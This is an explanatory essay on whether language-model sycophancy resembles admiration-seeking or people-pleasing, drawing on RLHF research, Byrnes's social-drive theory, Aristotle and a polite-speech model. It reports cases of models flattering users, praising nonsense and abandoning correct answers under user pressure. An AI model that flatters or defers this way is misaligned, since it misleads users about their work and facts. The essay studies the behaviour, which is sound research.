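# Seeking admiration and seeking to please: two approval drives, and which one language-model sycophancy resembles

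## What admiration-seeking, pleasing and caring each aim at

Approval-seeking is behaviour aimed at a favourable reaction from other people. Psychologists use the term both for people who crave admiration and for people who cannot bear to disappoint anyone. AI researchers have recently applied it to chatbots that flatter their users and agree with them too readily. It is not obvious that a single drive explains all three.

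A friend shows you a bad poem she has written and watches your face while you read it. You tell her it is wonderful.

Nobody listening could tell which of three aims you had in saying it. You might have wanted her to think well of you, as a generous friend or a person with an ear for poetry. You might have wanted her to feel good for the next ten minutes. Or you might have said it for her sake, because you believe that praise keeps beginners writing and that writing is good for her. In that case, you would have said something else if you had believed something different about beginners.

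The three motives differ in what would satisfy them. A person is *admiration-seeking* when he acts so that others think highly of him, whether or not they feel good or benefit. If you praise a friend's poem for this reason, you succeed if she comes away thinking you the sharpest reader she knows, even if she goes home miserable about the poem. Theriault, Young and Feldman Barrett (2021), following Adam Smith, point out that someone who cared only about reputation would have a motive only to *appear* to follow a norm. Similarly, an admiration-seeker doesn't need to be kind or discerning as long as his friend believes he is.

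*Pleasing* is acting so that another person feels good now, whether or not she thinks more of you for it. It succeeds if she smiles, even if she has forgotten by evening who said the nice thing. If somebody else had already cheered her up, you might have had nothing left to do.

*Care* is acting for another person's actual good, even when this displeases them or earns you no credit. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is giving someone a book, thinking they will enjoy it and find it useful. A happy evening contributes to the poet's good, but care for her succeeds only if she actually does better, for example if she is still writing next year and her poems have improved.

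In one respect, pleasing is closer to caring than to seeking admiration. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* gives the desire that another person be happy as a standard example of a desire for someone else's well-being, and the desire to become famous as a standard example of a self-interested one. By that classification, someone who wants his friend's happiness for its own sake has an altruistic desire, even if he thinks only about this evening and not about his friend's longer-term good.

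People also pursue one of these aims as a means to another. The same entry distinguishes ultimate desires, for things a person wants for their own sake, from instrumental desires, for things he wants because he thinks they lead to something else he wants. For example, you might want to go to Main Street because you want an espresso. If you cheer your friend up only because cheerful friends admire you, you are seeking admiration, and her pleasure is a means to it.

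In-Mind's *Altruism*, an article by psychologists who ran experiments on why people help, says that asking people about their ultimate goals is unreliable because they often do not know them or will not admit to them. Watching a single act does not help either if the act could serve two different goals. The article's solution is to change the situation so that the behaviour no longer serves one of the goals, and then see whether it persists. For example, if a student loses interest in a subject once the grades are in, that suggests the interest was a means to getting good grades.

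In their experiments the experimenters varied how easily a participant could walk away from another person's suffering. Participants who felt little concern for the sufferer helped less when escape was easy. Participants who felt a lot of concern went on helping, which is hard to explain if all they wanted was relief from their own distress. These psychologists are advocates of the view that true altruism exists, and one need not accept that verdict to borrow the method. Applied to the poem, it gives something like this:

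| What changes | Seeking admiration | Pleasing | Care |
|---|---|---|---|
| She will never learn who made the comment | No reason to praise | Praise | Praise, if praise keeps her writing |
| She admires blunt critics, though bluntness stings | Criticise | Praise | Whatever helps her write better |
| She is about to pay for five hundred printed copies | Praise, if it wins her regard | Praise | Warn her |

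Real people don't fit neatly into the table's categories. Some praise from habit, and some praise because they want to think well of *themselves*, which works just as well when the praise is anonymous. Someone might also want a friend to feel better and want to be the one who made her feel better. *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* cites a very similar desire, to be the one who relieves a friend's suffering, as one that some philosophers find hard to classify as either selfish or altruistic.

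"Approval-seeking" covers both admiration-seeking and pleasing, since both need a favourable reaction from the friend. It leaves out caring, which can continue even when she is annoyed. The word "approval" is ambiguous, because she can approve of you or simply like what she has just heard. Some theorists distinguish the two drives. In *Social drives 1*, Steven Byrnes, who writes about the brain's social instincts, roughly assigns them to separate innate rewards, Approval Reward and Sympathy Reward. A mathematical model of polite speech also gives each its own term. In ordinary talk, people associate admiration-seeking with the narcissist (in the non-clinical sense) and pleasing with the people-pleaser.

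### Sycophancy in language models

A large language model is a program that developers train on a vast amount of text to produce more text, and then train further to answer questions and hold conversations. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2026) defines a model's *sycophancy* as a tendency "to excessively agree with, flatter, or validate users", which are three different behaviours.

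*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) defines sycophantic agreement as a model agreeing with a user's claim that is wrong and contradicts the answer the model would otherwise give. In its example, a user claims that the answer to a problem is 5, and the model outputs 5, though without the claim it would output 6, the correct answer. Without the second condition, a model that agreed out of ignorance would count as sycophantic.

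*Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user who is supposed to be a teacher offers the sentence "The universe is the ground of a jumble of balance", which means next to nothing. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 praises its "poetic, contemplative quality". This is about the closest example in the research literature to the bad poem.

One measure of excessive praise compares the amount of praise in a reply, $P$, with the amount the situation warrants, $W$. The excess is $\max(0, P - W)$, so a reply that praises too little scores zero. $W$ rises with the gap between the quality of the user's contribution and what one would expect from that user. "Great job" is fine for a five-year-old who has done a simple sum but excessive for an engineer who has done the same one. By this measure, 12.0% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's replies and 15.1% of GPT-5.4's contained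 excessive praise. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate varied widely by subject, with 41.9% on moral reasoning and 0.3% on chemistry questions. Poems have no answer key, so their rate is presumably closer to the one for moral reasoning.

*Validation of a user's conduct.* Cheng and colleagues found that eleven models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The Decoder describes one item from the study, in which a user asked whether it was all right to hang their rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins. The top-voted human answer on Reddit explained that the lack of bins meant visitors should take their rubbish home. OpenAI's GPT-4o called the user's intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that the park had no bins.

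A reply can validate a user by disagreeing with them, as when a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model replies "You did what's right for you". A test that counts only agreement with stated claims would miss this flattery.

Most of the research has still focused on agreement. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers and counted 44 on models openly endorsing a user's factual or logical error, but only 12 on open praise of the user's abilities, character or work.

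### How a rater's liking becomes a reward

The usual explanation for all this is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. By the time it starts, a model has already been through pretraining on a huge body of text and fine-tuning on example questions with good answers. Now people compare pairs of replies to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict their choices by giving each reply a score. Training then adjusts the language model so that it produces replies with higher scores. In the Bradley-Terry model, a common way to turn choices into scores, the probability that a rater picks reply A over reply B is

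$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores. Suppose a user submits the bad poem, and sixty raters in a hundred prefer "This is wonderful" to "The second stanza doesn't work." A reward model that fits those choices scores the flattering reply about 0.4 higher, and training pushes towards it.

There is evidence that raters lean this way. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites an analysis of existing preference data in which replies that matched a user's views were more likely to win. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when such a lean changes the model. To a first approximation, training makes endorsement of the user's belief more common if, among the replies the model would have given before this stage of training, those that endorse the belief earn a higher learned reward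 on average than those that do not. In their computational experiments, such reward gaps were common and shifted the model's behaviour in every configuration they tried.

That makes RLHF a real mechanism, though probably not the whole cause. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy after each stage of training in three openly documented models. After fine-tuning but before any preference training, the models already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they showed after preference training. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in only four of nine comparisons. But the models were small, and their preference training used methods related to RLHF that learn from raters' choices without a separate reward model, so the result may not apply to the largest commercial systems.

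Researchers also disagree about where the behaviour starts. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found that models fresh from pretraining rarely dropped a stated answer when a user objected, whereas every model with later training did drop its answers. Yang and colleagues found high rates of much the same behaviour straight after pretraining. Models at that stage have not been trained in conversation, so the results probably depend a good deal on how researchers present the objection.

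When comparing models with people, it matters more that a rating doesn't record why the rater preferred a response. A rater who picks "This is wonderful" may have enjoyed reading it, thought the model perceptive, or judged that encouragement would help the poet. The reward is the same in each case. RLHF training therefore raises the same puzzle as the poem, because it rewards approval, and approval is compatible with seeking admiration, pleasing and caring.

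The model's behaviour also need not track approval just because training rewarded approval. The philosophers Piccinini and Schulz, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, argue that an organism can acquire through reward an ultimate desire for someone else's well-being. The source of the desire is selfish in their sense, but its object is still the other person's good. For example, a child whose parents praise her for sharing may end up generous when nobody is looking. The point applies to language models even if they have no desires, because what their behaviour responds to can differ from what training rewarded.

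### Which drive, and whether one label will do

Does the sycophancy of current models resemble the wish to be admired or the wish to please? And does using a single label for both hide failures that have different causes and need different remedies?

There is already some reason to worry about the label "sycophancy". *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) argues that two models with the same sycophancy score may fail for different reasons, one seeking social approval and the other avoiding conflict, and that the same fix need not work for both. That is a conjecture about causes, but the measurements do disagree enough to justify caution about a single score. Ye and colleagues note that Google's Gemini ranks as the most sycophantic model tested on one benchmark, which tests whether a model abandons correct answers under pressure, and as the least on another, which tests validation and indirectness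 in personal advice. They also surveyed 106 experts, about 94% of whom agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current AI systems. The experts disagreed substantially about which behaviours count: flattery did, but softened feedback, which many people would offer the poet, did not reliably count.

Comparing language-model sycophancy to a human drive needs some care. A sycophant, in the dictionary sense, flatters the powerful for his own advantage. In *Complacent, Not Sycophantic*, Germani and Spitale (2026) object that a language model cannot be a sycophant because it has no interests and no notion of advantage. They prefer to call models "complacent", meaning that the models fail to challenge the user, and they think talk of sycophants draws attention away from the developers who set the rewards. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) likewise note in *Sycophancy Claims about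 Language Models* that the historical word assumes human agency and motivation.

AI researchers have often used "sycophancy" to mean something closer to pleasing. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra's 2021 description of sycophants as people who will do whatever it takes "to make you short-term happy", or to satisfy the letter of your instructions, regardless of long-term consequences. Her description doesn't mention sycophants seeking an advantage for themselves.

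The objection is fair against reading motives into models, but it does not rule out comparing behaviour and its causes, which assumes nothing about what a model feels, or whether it feels anything. "Complacent" is also too coarse a word, because it does not distinguish a reply that spares the user's feelings from one that makes the model look good. These can differ when, for example, a visibly upset user wrongly insists that a model has made a mistake. A model behaving like someone who seeks to please would concede and apologise, while one behaving like someone who seeks admiration would more likely defend its answer, unless conceding happened to look gracious. One could check whether appearances made the difference by changing who is watching.

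## Theories of one approval drive or several

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle sorts agreeable people by motive. Some "praise everything and never oppose", and think it their duty to cause no pain to anyone they meet. A man who does this with no further aim is "obsequious or too nice", in a modernised translation of *Book 4*. A man who does it for money, or for things that money buys, is a flatterer.

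The obsequious man fits the definition of pleasing almost exactly. But the flatterer doesn't fit the definition of admiration-seeking, because he could be content for his patron to despise him as long as the patron pays. The dictionary sycophant is a flatterer in this sense, rather than a narcissist or a people-pleaser.

Aristotle puts the churlish man, who opposes everything and doesn't care whom he hurts, at the opposite extreme from the obsequious man. The good state between them has no name, but Aristotle compares it to friendship without the affection. Someone in this state also likes giving pleasure for its own sake, but he refuses when the pleasure would be dishonourable or harmful, and he will cause a small pain now for the sake of a great pleasure later. On this view the obsequious man's wish to please is not odd in itself, but nothing in him overrules it.

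The admiration-seeker is harder to find in Aristotle. The vain man is the obvious candidate, but his mistake is about his own worth. He thinks he deserves great honours when he doesn't, and he dresses up and talks about his good luck as though it earned him honour. The proud man, whom Aristotle admires, also cares about honour and differs from the vain man mainly in deserving it.

The boaster is a closer match. He claims qualities he lacks, sometimes for reputation and sometimes for money, and one can often tell which motive he has from what he claims. A boaster who wants reputation claims whatever wins praise, while one who wants money claims a skill that his neighbours need and can't easily check, such as a physician's or a seer's.

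Aristotle also explains why people who want honour love flattery. He thinks most people would rather be loved than love, and that being loved feels much like being honoured. A flatterer poses as a friend of lower standing who loves more than he is loved, so people who want honour enjoy his company. Aristotle says they want honour from the powerful as a sign of favours to come, and from good people as confirmation that they are right to think well of themselves.

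His contrasting example is mothers who give their children to others to bring up. They go on loving their children and "seem to be satisfied if they see them prospering", though the children don't know them and give them no credit or anything else in return.

These distinctions are between aims, but a single mechanism could still produce several aims. Steven Byrnes has proposed a mechanism of roughly this kind.

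### Byrnes's Approval Reward

Byrnes thinks the brain works by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to repeat whatever earns it a reward signal. *Social drives 1* reserves the term *innate drive* for circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem that send out reward signals. A *desire* is a concept, such as world peace or a nap, that a person has learned to see as good in itself because it was active just before a reward arrived. A desire soon fades if it stops predicting reward. So one person's desire to impress and another's desire to please could have grown out of the same drive.

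His hypothetical circuit responds to other people's feelings. Its effect depends on whether you regard the other person as a friend or an enemy, and on whether she is thinking about you. When a friend seems happy and is thinking about something else, you get Sympathy Reward. When a friend has good feelings while thinking about you, you get Approval Reward. You get two other rewards from enemies, one for seeing them suffer and one for provoking them. The circuit fires more strongly for people who seem important, so a compliment from someone you admire is more rewarding than one from a passer-by.

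As far as Byrnes knows, nobody has yet found the neurons that would record who is a friend and who is an enemy. He also grants in *Social drives 1* that "two or three or seven different circuits" could just as well have produced the same behaviour.

Byrnes derives three kinds of behaviour from Approval Reward, one of which is seeking credit and avoiding blame. If you help a friend, she feels good about you, and if you let her down, she feels bad about you. When credit-seeking goes well, people call it a desire to help. When it goes badly, people jockey for credit, pretend not to notice problems, sugar-coat the truth and lie, and Byrnes lists sycophancy with these behaviours.

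A friend can also be glad to see you when you have done nothing for her. People enjoy and pursue this, which gives them a motive to seek liking and admiration. Byrnes once thought this motive was a separate innate drive, but he has since changed his mind.

Finally, people follow norms because they get the reward when those they look up to approve of their behavior. This is why thirteen-year-olds copy seventeen-year-olds and ignore forty-year-olds.

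A rival theory treats prestige as the basic goal and everything else as a means of getting it. Byrnes compares the two theories using the example of bringing good news to Zoe. On the prestige theory, you look forward to telling her because her happiness will make her like or admire you a little more in future. Byrnes thinks her happiness when you tell her is itself the reward, and any rise in her opinion of you is incidental. He calls the dispute minor because both theories predict "more-or-less" the same behaviour.

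The two theories sometimes make different predictions, though. Suppose that Zoe is an old friend whose memory is failing, and that by evening she will have forgotten who brought the news. Byrnes's theory predicts that you will still look forward to telling her. Under the prestige theory, you have no reason to, unless someone else is watching or you do it out of habit. Most people probably would look forward to it. That is mild evidence against the prestige theory, but they would also look forward to it if they simply wanted Zoe to be happy.

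A reader also objected that Approval Reward might explain why people keep punishing norm-breakers but not why they started, since punishment wins approval only where people already take it as a sign of good values. Byrnes replied that the earliest punishments come from ordinary anger at people who get in one's way. Once onlookers learn that anger shows what a person values, showing anger can win approval. This reply is plausible, but it means that Approval Reward can't explain everything he groups under it without the rewards for hostility.

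In the same discussion, Byrnes extended the theory to narcissistic personality disorder. He suggested that it comes mainly from unusually strong bodily arousal when someone pays attention to you, for example by making eye contact. In his theory, arousal multiplies the reward, so all the effects of Approval Reward would be unusually strong too. He explains sociopathy by low arousal, which would weaken both Approval Reward and Sympathy Reward.

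He called his suggestion about narcissism a low-confidence "hot-take". He wrote that most of what he knows about the disorder comes from a handful of blog posts, videos and podcasts, and that he had not heard of the distinction between overt and covert narcissism until a reader raised it. His suggestion therefore carries little weight as a claim about patients, whom clinicians have studied directly, and is more useful for showing what a one-drive theory implies. If it is right, narcissists have an excess of the same drive that makes ordinary people helpful, and they would dread disappointing people as well as crave their praise.

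### Two ways to please

Sympathy Reward gives people a reason to make others feel good even when they get no credit for it. This is often kindness, but several of the failures that *Social drives 1* describes look a lot like people-pleasing. The drive responds to how the other person *seems* to be doing, so it can switch off when she hides her distress. It can lead you to make someone feel better now while leaving her worse off later. It also lets people manipulate you by displaying the right emotions.

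Taken far enough, sympathy would give you some motive to slip an antidepressant into an unhappy friend's drink against her wishes. Byrnes thinks Approval Reward is what usually stops people. This reverses the usual view that caring what others think is selfish and wanting them to be happy is good. A person who praises bad poems out of sympathy might praise fewer of them if he worried more about looking like a flatterer.

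Pleasing can therefore come from either reward. You may want Zoe to feel good *about you*, which one could call pleasing for credit, or her feeling good may be enough, which one could call pleasing from sympathy. The two look alike from the outside, but in Byrnes's theory pleasing for credit comes from the same reward as admiration-seeking, and pleasing from sympathy comes from a different one. Whether the theory has one drive or two depends on whether one counts circuits or rewards.

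In practice, Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward mix. People who relieve someone's suffering tend to end up feeling better than they did before they noticed it. Sympathy Reward would only return them to their earlier mood, so Byrnes attributes the extra good feeling to Approval Reward. He also reports that the few times he talked to famous people he admired, he felt a strong pull towards "wanting to make them immediately happy and impressed with me".

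Byrnes uses that pull to explain why powerful people end up surrounded by flunkies. The powerful enjoy approval and can choose their company, and their underlings care most about the approval of important people. This is close to what Aristotle says about honour and flattery, except that Byrnes's flunky needn't be after money and may really want the powerful person to be happy.

### Tests that tell the aims apart

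Suppose Zoe's memory is intact, she has been waiting to hear about a job, and you have just learned that she got it. For each of the three aims, the table shows how we would expect a person with only that aim to react.

| What happens | Admiration-seeking | Pleasing for credit | Pleasing from sympathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A colleague rings her first and gets the credit | Disappointed | Disappointed | Content |
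| You ring; she is delighted with you for a minute but thinks no more highly of you | Disappointed | Content | Content |
| You warn her off the job; she admires your judgement but is hurt | Content | Disappointed, if she blames you for the hurt | Disappointed |
| You can do her a favour that nobody will ever find out about | Little reason to do it | Little reason to do it | As much reason as ever |

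No single test separates all three aims. If a colleague rings first, or if the favour is secret, a person acting from sympathy reacts differently from someone who wants admiration or someone who wants credit, but those two react the same way. To tell those two apart, you need a case where Zoe's mood and her opinion of you change independently, such as when she is delighted but no more impressed, or impressed but hurt.

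The table also leaves out care, which is hard to tell from sympathy when what makes a person feel good is also good for them. Distinguishing care from sympathy requires a case where feeling good and doing well diverge, such as that of the poet who is about to pay for five hundred printed copies.

A person who sometimes does favours in secret may still want credit. Byrnes thinks that merely imagining someone's reaction produces a faint Approval Reward, and that some people do this perhaps ten thousand times a day. People can therefore feel a little of this reward even when they are certain that nobody will find out. Byrnes compares this to sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside and feeling anxious despite knowing that it can't get out. A better test of whether someone wants credit is how much less he helps when he knows that nobody will find out.

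Byrnes doubts that experiments of this sort would settle much. A reader of *Social drives 1* proposed one on private guilt, which would vary whether anyone could discover the wrong and whether the wrongdoer could still make amends. Byrnes answered that he could easily explain the result whichever way it came out, partly because experimenters don't know what their participants are thinking about. This counts against the theory in its present form, because a result that it could explain either way cannot support it. The tests in the table are less open to this problem because they are meant to identify only what a person is seeking, not which circuit, if any, produced that aim.

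### What it would mean for a language model to have a drive

The same tests can apply to a language model if they use what the model does in place of "content" and "disappointed". In the most modest sense, saying that a model has a drive means that its behaviour keeps tracking one outcome when circumstances change. A model with a drive to please would praise users who like praise and criticise users who enjoy criticism. It would have no reason to do either if the user would never see the reply.

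Researchers already study goals in AI systems this way. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested whether the apparent goal of one agent, a language model that takes actions in an environment, persisted through changes to that environment. The agent's behaviour held up under changes that left the task equally difficult, but irrelevant cues that resembled goals affected it.

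The researchers tested the agent's abilities first, because an agent that can't reach a goal looks much like one that doesn't have that goal. Similarly, a model might keep flattering an irritated user only because it hasn't detected her irritation.

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly distinguishes ability from goal, by assessing how far a model uses its abilities towards a given goal. Most of the models it covers, from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, were not fully goal-directed. Those companies have since released much more capable models, so the finding may be out of date.

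*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because any measurement shows only how well a formal model fits the system. This objection applies to every theory of approval drives, but it only slightly weakens a comparison between drives. The claim that sycophancy resembles pleasing more than admiration-seeking is itself about fit, since it means that one description predicts a language model's replies better than the other.

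### Sycophancy as a habit with no aim

Language-model sycophancy may be a learned habit of output that involves neither drive. On this view, training made agreeable replies more likely in certain contexts, and the model produces them there whether or not anyone ends up pleased or impressed. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) comes close to combining this view with the view that sycophancy seeks to please. It defines AI sycophancy by its orientation towards pleasing or affirming the user, yet denies that AI systems have intentionality or conscious goals. These claims are compatible if the orientation is a property of the message and not a desire in the system that produced it.

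Germani and Spitale argue most bluntly that no drive is involved. They write that language models "do not perform X in order to achieve Y", and they attribute the models' outputs to optimisation and statistical patterns. Instead of discussing motives, they suggest measuring how sensitive a model is to the way a user frames a question, and how often it corrects a false premise without being asked.

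Pointing to optimisation doesn't settle the question, because reward can create a real aim, as parents' praise for sharing may do in a child.

Byrnes's theory suggests a better reason to expect habits in chatbots. People keep receiving rewards all their lives, and a desire fades when it no longer predicts reward. Developers generally release a chatbot with its weights fixed after training, so if its flattery stops pleasing people, no reward signal corrects it during the conversation. The model can still adapt to what the user types, but it may not.

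The best evidence for the no-drive reading comes from Shapira, Cheng and Orgad's *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026). They argue that sycophantic agreement is a by-product of a useful process, in which a model revises its answer based on any information in the conversation. They gave four recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic multiple-choice questions that the models could answer correctly, added a claim in favour of a plausible wrong answer, and varied who made the claim.

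Models adopted a wrong answer far more often when it came from an apparently credible source, such as an expert or a reference work, than when it came from the user. The more accurate a source's stated record, the more often they followed it. When the user and a more trustworthy source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer chose the source's more often than the user's. If models agreed in order to win the user's approval, the user's claims should have influenced them most.

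In the next experiment, Shapira and colleagues told the models either that the user would see their answer and might respond, or that only an independent grader would see it. The user's false claim shifted the answers by a similar amount in both conditions. A separate check confirmed that the models understood who the audience was and could act on it.

This result counts against all three aims in the table. A user who never sees the answer can't admire the model for it, feel warmly towards the model or enjoy the agreement. For the same reason, the experiment can't show which of the three a model's aim would resemble, if it had one. Telling them apart would take a test more like the secret favour, where the user benefits without learning whom to thank.

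Shapira and colleagues also found that deference to users and openness to good information rise and fall together. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and a credible source's suggestion 27% of the time, compared with 78% and 98% for Claude Sonnet 5. In open-weight models, the researchers switched off a tiny set of weights that supported sycophancy. The models became less sycophantic but also less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources, while their other abilities stayed largely intact. If sycophancy came from a drive aimed specifically at users' approval, removing it would not obviously make models less willing to accept those corrections.

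This evidence has gaps. In both audience conditions, the researchers told the models that their scores depended only on factual correctness, which may have suppressed any tendency to please. The models also followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party. They may have treated the user as better informed, but a tendency to please the user would produce the same difference.

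These experiments all concern factual agreement, and updating is a much less natural explanation of praise. A user's claim that the answer is 5 is some evidence, however weak, that it is 5, but a user who shares a bad poem without comment has given no evidence that it is good.

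## A mathematical model that separates kindness from looking good

Bob recites a poem and asks Ann, who knows a lot about poems, how it was. She thinks it deserves zero hearts out of three. *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals* (Yoon, Tessler and colleagues, 2020) presents a mathematical model that predicts which of eight answers she will give. Each answer starts with "it was" or "it wasn't" and ends with "terrible", "bad", "good" or "amazing".

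The polite-speech model gives Ann three goals. She may want to tell Bob what she really thinks, to make him feel good, or to make him think she is a certain kind of person. The second goal is pleasing. The third is directed at herself, as admiration-seeking is, though the model covers only wanting to seem kind and wanting to seem honest.

### How Ann and Bob reason about each other

This is a Rational Speech Act model, in which speakers choose words by predicting how a listener will interpret them, and listeners interpret words by considering why a speaker would choose them. This reasoning could continue forever, so the model starts with a Bob who doesn't think about Ann's motives.

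This Bob is the *literal listener*, $L_0$. He hears a phrase $w$ and updates his beliefs about the number of hearts $s$ using only what the words mean:

$$P_{L_0}(s \mid w) \propto \mathcal{L}(w, s)\,P(s)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}(w,s)$ is how well the phrase fits a poem with $s$ hearts, and $P(s)$ is what Bob believed beforehand. He has no idea how good his poem was, so all four ratings start out equally likely. Yoon and colleagues estimated $\mathcal{L}(w,s)$ by asking a separate group of people. A formal re-implementation of *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals* lists the raw answers. All 49 people accepted "terrible" for a poem with no hearts, and 26 accepted it for a poem with one. One person accepted "amazing" for a poem with no hearts.

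The *first-order speaker*, $S_1$, is an Ann who expects to be taken literally. She weighs honesty against kindness:

$$U_{S_1}(w; s; \phi) = \phi \ln P_{L_0}(s \mid w) + (1-\phi)\,\mathbb{E}_{P_{L_0}(s \mid w)}[V(s)] - C(w)$$

The logarithm measures how well the phrase conveys her real opinion. It is zero if Bob ends up certain of the true rating, and it falls without limit as he finds the true rating less believable. The next term is the average value of the ratings Bob now thinks possible. The value $V(s)$ is the number of hearts, so he feels three times as good about three hearts as about one. $C(w)$ is a small penalty for longer phrases. The number $\phi$, which runs from 0 to 1, is the share of her concern that goes to being informative, and the rest goes to how Bob feels.

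Ann chooses phrase $w$ with probability proportional to $\exp(\alpha U)$, so the larger $\alpha$ is, the more likely she is to pick the phrase that scores highest.

A more worldly Bob, the *pragmatic listener* $L_1$, knows that Ann might just be being nice. When he hears "amazing", he can explain it by a good poem or by a kind Ann. He therefore works out both unknowns together:

$$P_{L_1}(s, \phi \mid w) \propto P_{S_1}(w \mid s, \phi)\,P(s)\,P(\phi)$$

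Finally, the *second-order speaker*, $S_2$, is an Ann who knows that Bob will ask himself whether she was just being nice. She chooses her words to maximise

$$U_{\text{total}} = \omega_{\text{inf}}\,U_{\text{inf}} + \omega_{\text{soc}}\,U_{\text{soc}} + \omega_{\text{pres}}\,U_{\text{pres}} - C(w)$$

where

$$U_{\text{inf}} = \ln P_{L_1}(s \mid w), \qquad U_{\text{soc}} = \mathbb{E}_{P_{L_1}(s \mid w)}[V(s)], \qquad U_{\text{pres}} = \ln P_{L_1}(\phi \mid w)$$

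*Informational utility* is high when Bob can tell what Ann really thinks. *Social utility* is high when he ends up believing his poem was good. *Presentational utility* is high when he ends up believing that Ann has the mix of honesty and kindness she wants him to see in her. The three $\omega$ weights measure how much each goal matters to her, and they add up to one.

For the worldly Ann, $\phi$ describes what she wants Bob to *think* she cares about, instead of what she actually cares about. If her $\omega_{\text{pres}}$ is high and her $\phi$ is near 0, she badly wants to look kind, but her social weight could still be zero.

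Only the informational term depends on the true rating $s$, so if Ann cared only about Bob's feelings, or only about her image, she would say the same thing about every poem.

The model has no separate term for care. In the version Yoon and colleagues tested, $V$ counts only the hearts Bob thinks he has earned. They note that social utility could also take the future into account, which would help explain why being informative is often the nice thing to do. If Bob were about to pay for five hundred printed copies, for example, a $V$ that included his regret next year would favour telling him the truth tonight.

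### When a simple speaker lies, hedges or tells the truth

The following numbers are an illustration, not data from the experiment. Ann thinks the poem deserves no hearts, and she can say only "terrible", "not amazing" or "amazing". To a literal Bob, "terrible" means no hearts. "Not amazing" means none, one or two, with equal probability. "Amazing" means three hearts, with a 1% chance of none. Ignoring the cost of words and assuming that Ann always picks the best phrase, her utilities are:

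- "Terrible": $\phi \ln 1 + (1-\phi) \times 0 = 0$
- "Not amazing": $\phi \ln \tfrac{1}{3} + (1-\phi) \times 1 \approx 1 - 2.10\phi$
- "Amazing": $\phi \ln 0.01 + (1-\phi) \times 2.97 \approx 2.97 - 7.58\phi$

| φ | "Terrible" | "Not amazing" | "Amazing" | Ann says |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.58 | 1.45 | "Amazing" |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 | −0.06 | "Not amazing" |
| 0.6 | 0 | −0.26 | −1.58 | "Terrible" |

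The lie and the hedge are equally good when $2.97 - 7.58\phi = 1 - 2.10\phi$, which gives a $\phi$ of about 0.36. The hedge and the blunt truth are equally good when $1 - 2.10\phi = 0$, which gives a $\phi$ of about 0.48. So Ann lies when $\phi$ is below 0.36, hedges between 0.36 and 0.48, and is blunt above that.

The result is sensitive to the 1% figure. If "amazing" could never describe a poem with no hearts, the logarithm would be minus infinity, and Ann would never lie if she cared at all about honesty. If the chance were 5% instead, she would lie when her weight on honesty was below about 0.49, be blunt above that, and never hedge. An Ann who balances honesty against kindness can therefore hedge, but only within a narrow range of weights and only under certain assumptions about what the words mean.

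### Why wanting to look kind and honest favours hedging

Suppose Bob knows that Ann follows these rules, but knows neither her $\phi$ nor how many hearts she gave him. In this illustration, if she gave one or two hearts, she always says "not amazing", because the other two phrases rule those ratings out. If she gave three, she always says "amazing". Bob can infer from her words what she is probably like. The table shows how much more or less likely each kind of Ann becomes after she speaks, where 1 means no change.

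| Bob hears | Mostly kind (φ below 0.36) | Balanced (0.36 to 0.48) | Mostly honest (above 0.48) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Amazing" | 1.47 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| "Not amazing" | 0.94 | 1.42 | 0.94 |
| "Terrible" | 0 | 0 | 1.91 |

Presentational utility is the logarithm of these numbers, up to a constant. If Ann wants to look kind, her best choice is "amazing". If she wants to look both kind and honest, it is "not amazing", because only balanced speakers would say that about both a hopeless poem and a middling one. If she wants to look honest, it is "terrible", because no kind person would say it. Her final choice also depends on the other two goals and their weights.

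The full model, with all eight phrases, follows the same pattern. Wanting to look kind leads to exaggerated praise, and wanting to look honest leads to direct criticism. Wanting to look both kind and honest is the only presentational goal that favours hedges such as "not terrible" and "not bad".

If Ann cared only about looking honest, she would call good poems terrible too, because $U_{\text{pres}}$ doesn't depend on how good the poem is. Yoon and colleagues point out that someone who wants to appear informative should speak more negatively than someone who really is informative. They suggest that a group could become overly critical because everyone in it wants to look honest.

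The self-directed goal can therefore produce flattery or harshness, depending on what the speaker wants to be known for.

### What people expected Ann to say

Yoon and colleagues tested the model on 202 people in the United States, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each participant read twelve scenarios, which combined four ratings with three goals for Ann: to give accurate feedback, to make Bob feel good, or both. For each scenario, participants picked what Ann would be most likely to say. The researchers never mentioned how Ann might want to look, because they expected this goal to arise by itself when she could not be both kind and honest. They had developed the model on similar earlier experiments, but they registered the analysis of this one in advance.

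People chose hedges such as "it wasn't terrible" most often for bad performances when Ann wanted to be both kind and informative. The effect was larger compared with the informative goal than with the kind goal, but it was clear in both comparisons.

The researchers tested whether the model needed all three goals by refitting it with some of them removed. They compared the versions using Bayes factors, which measure how much more probable the data are under one version than another and penalise versions that are unnecessarily flexible.

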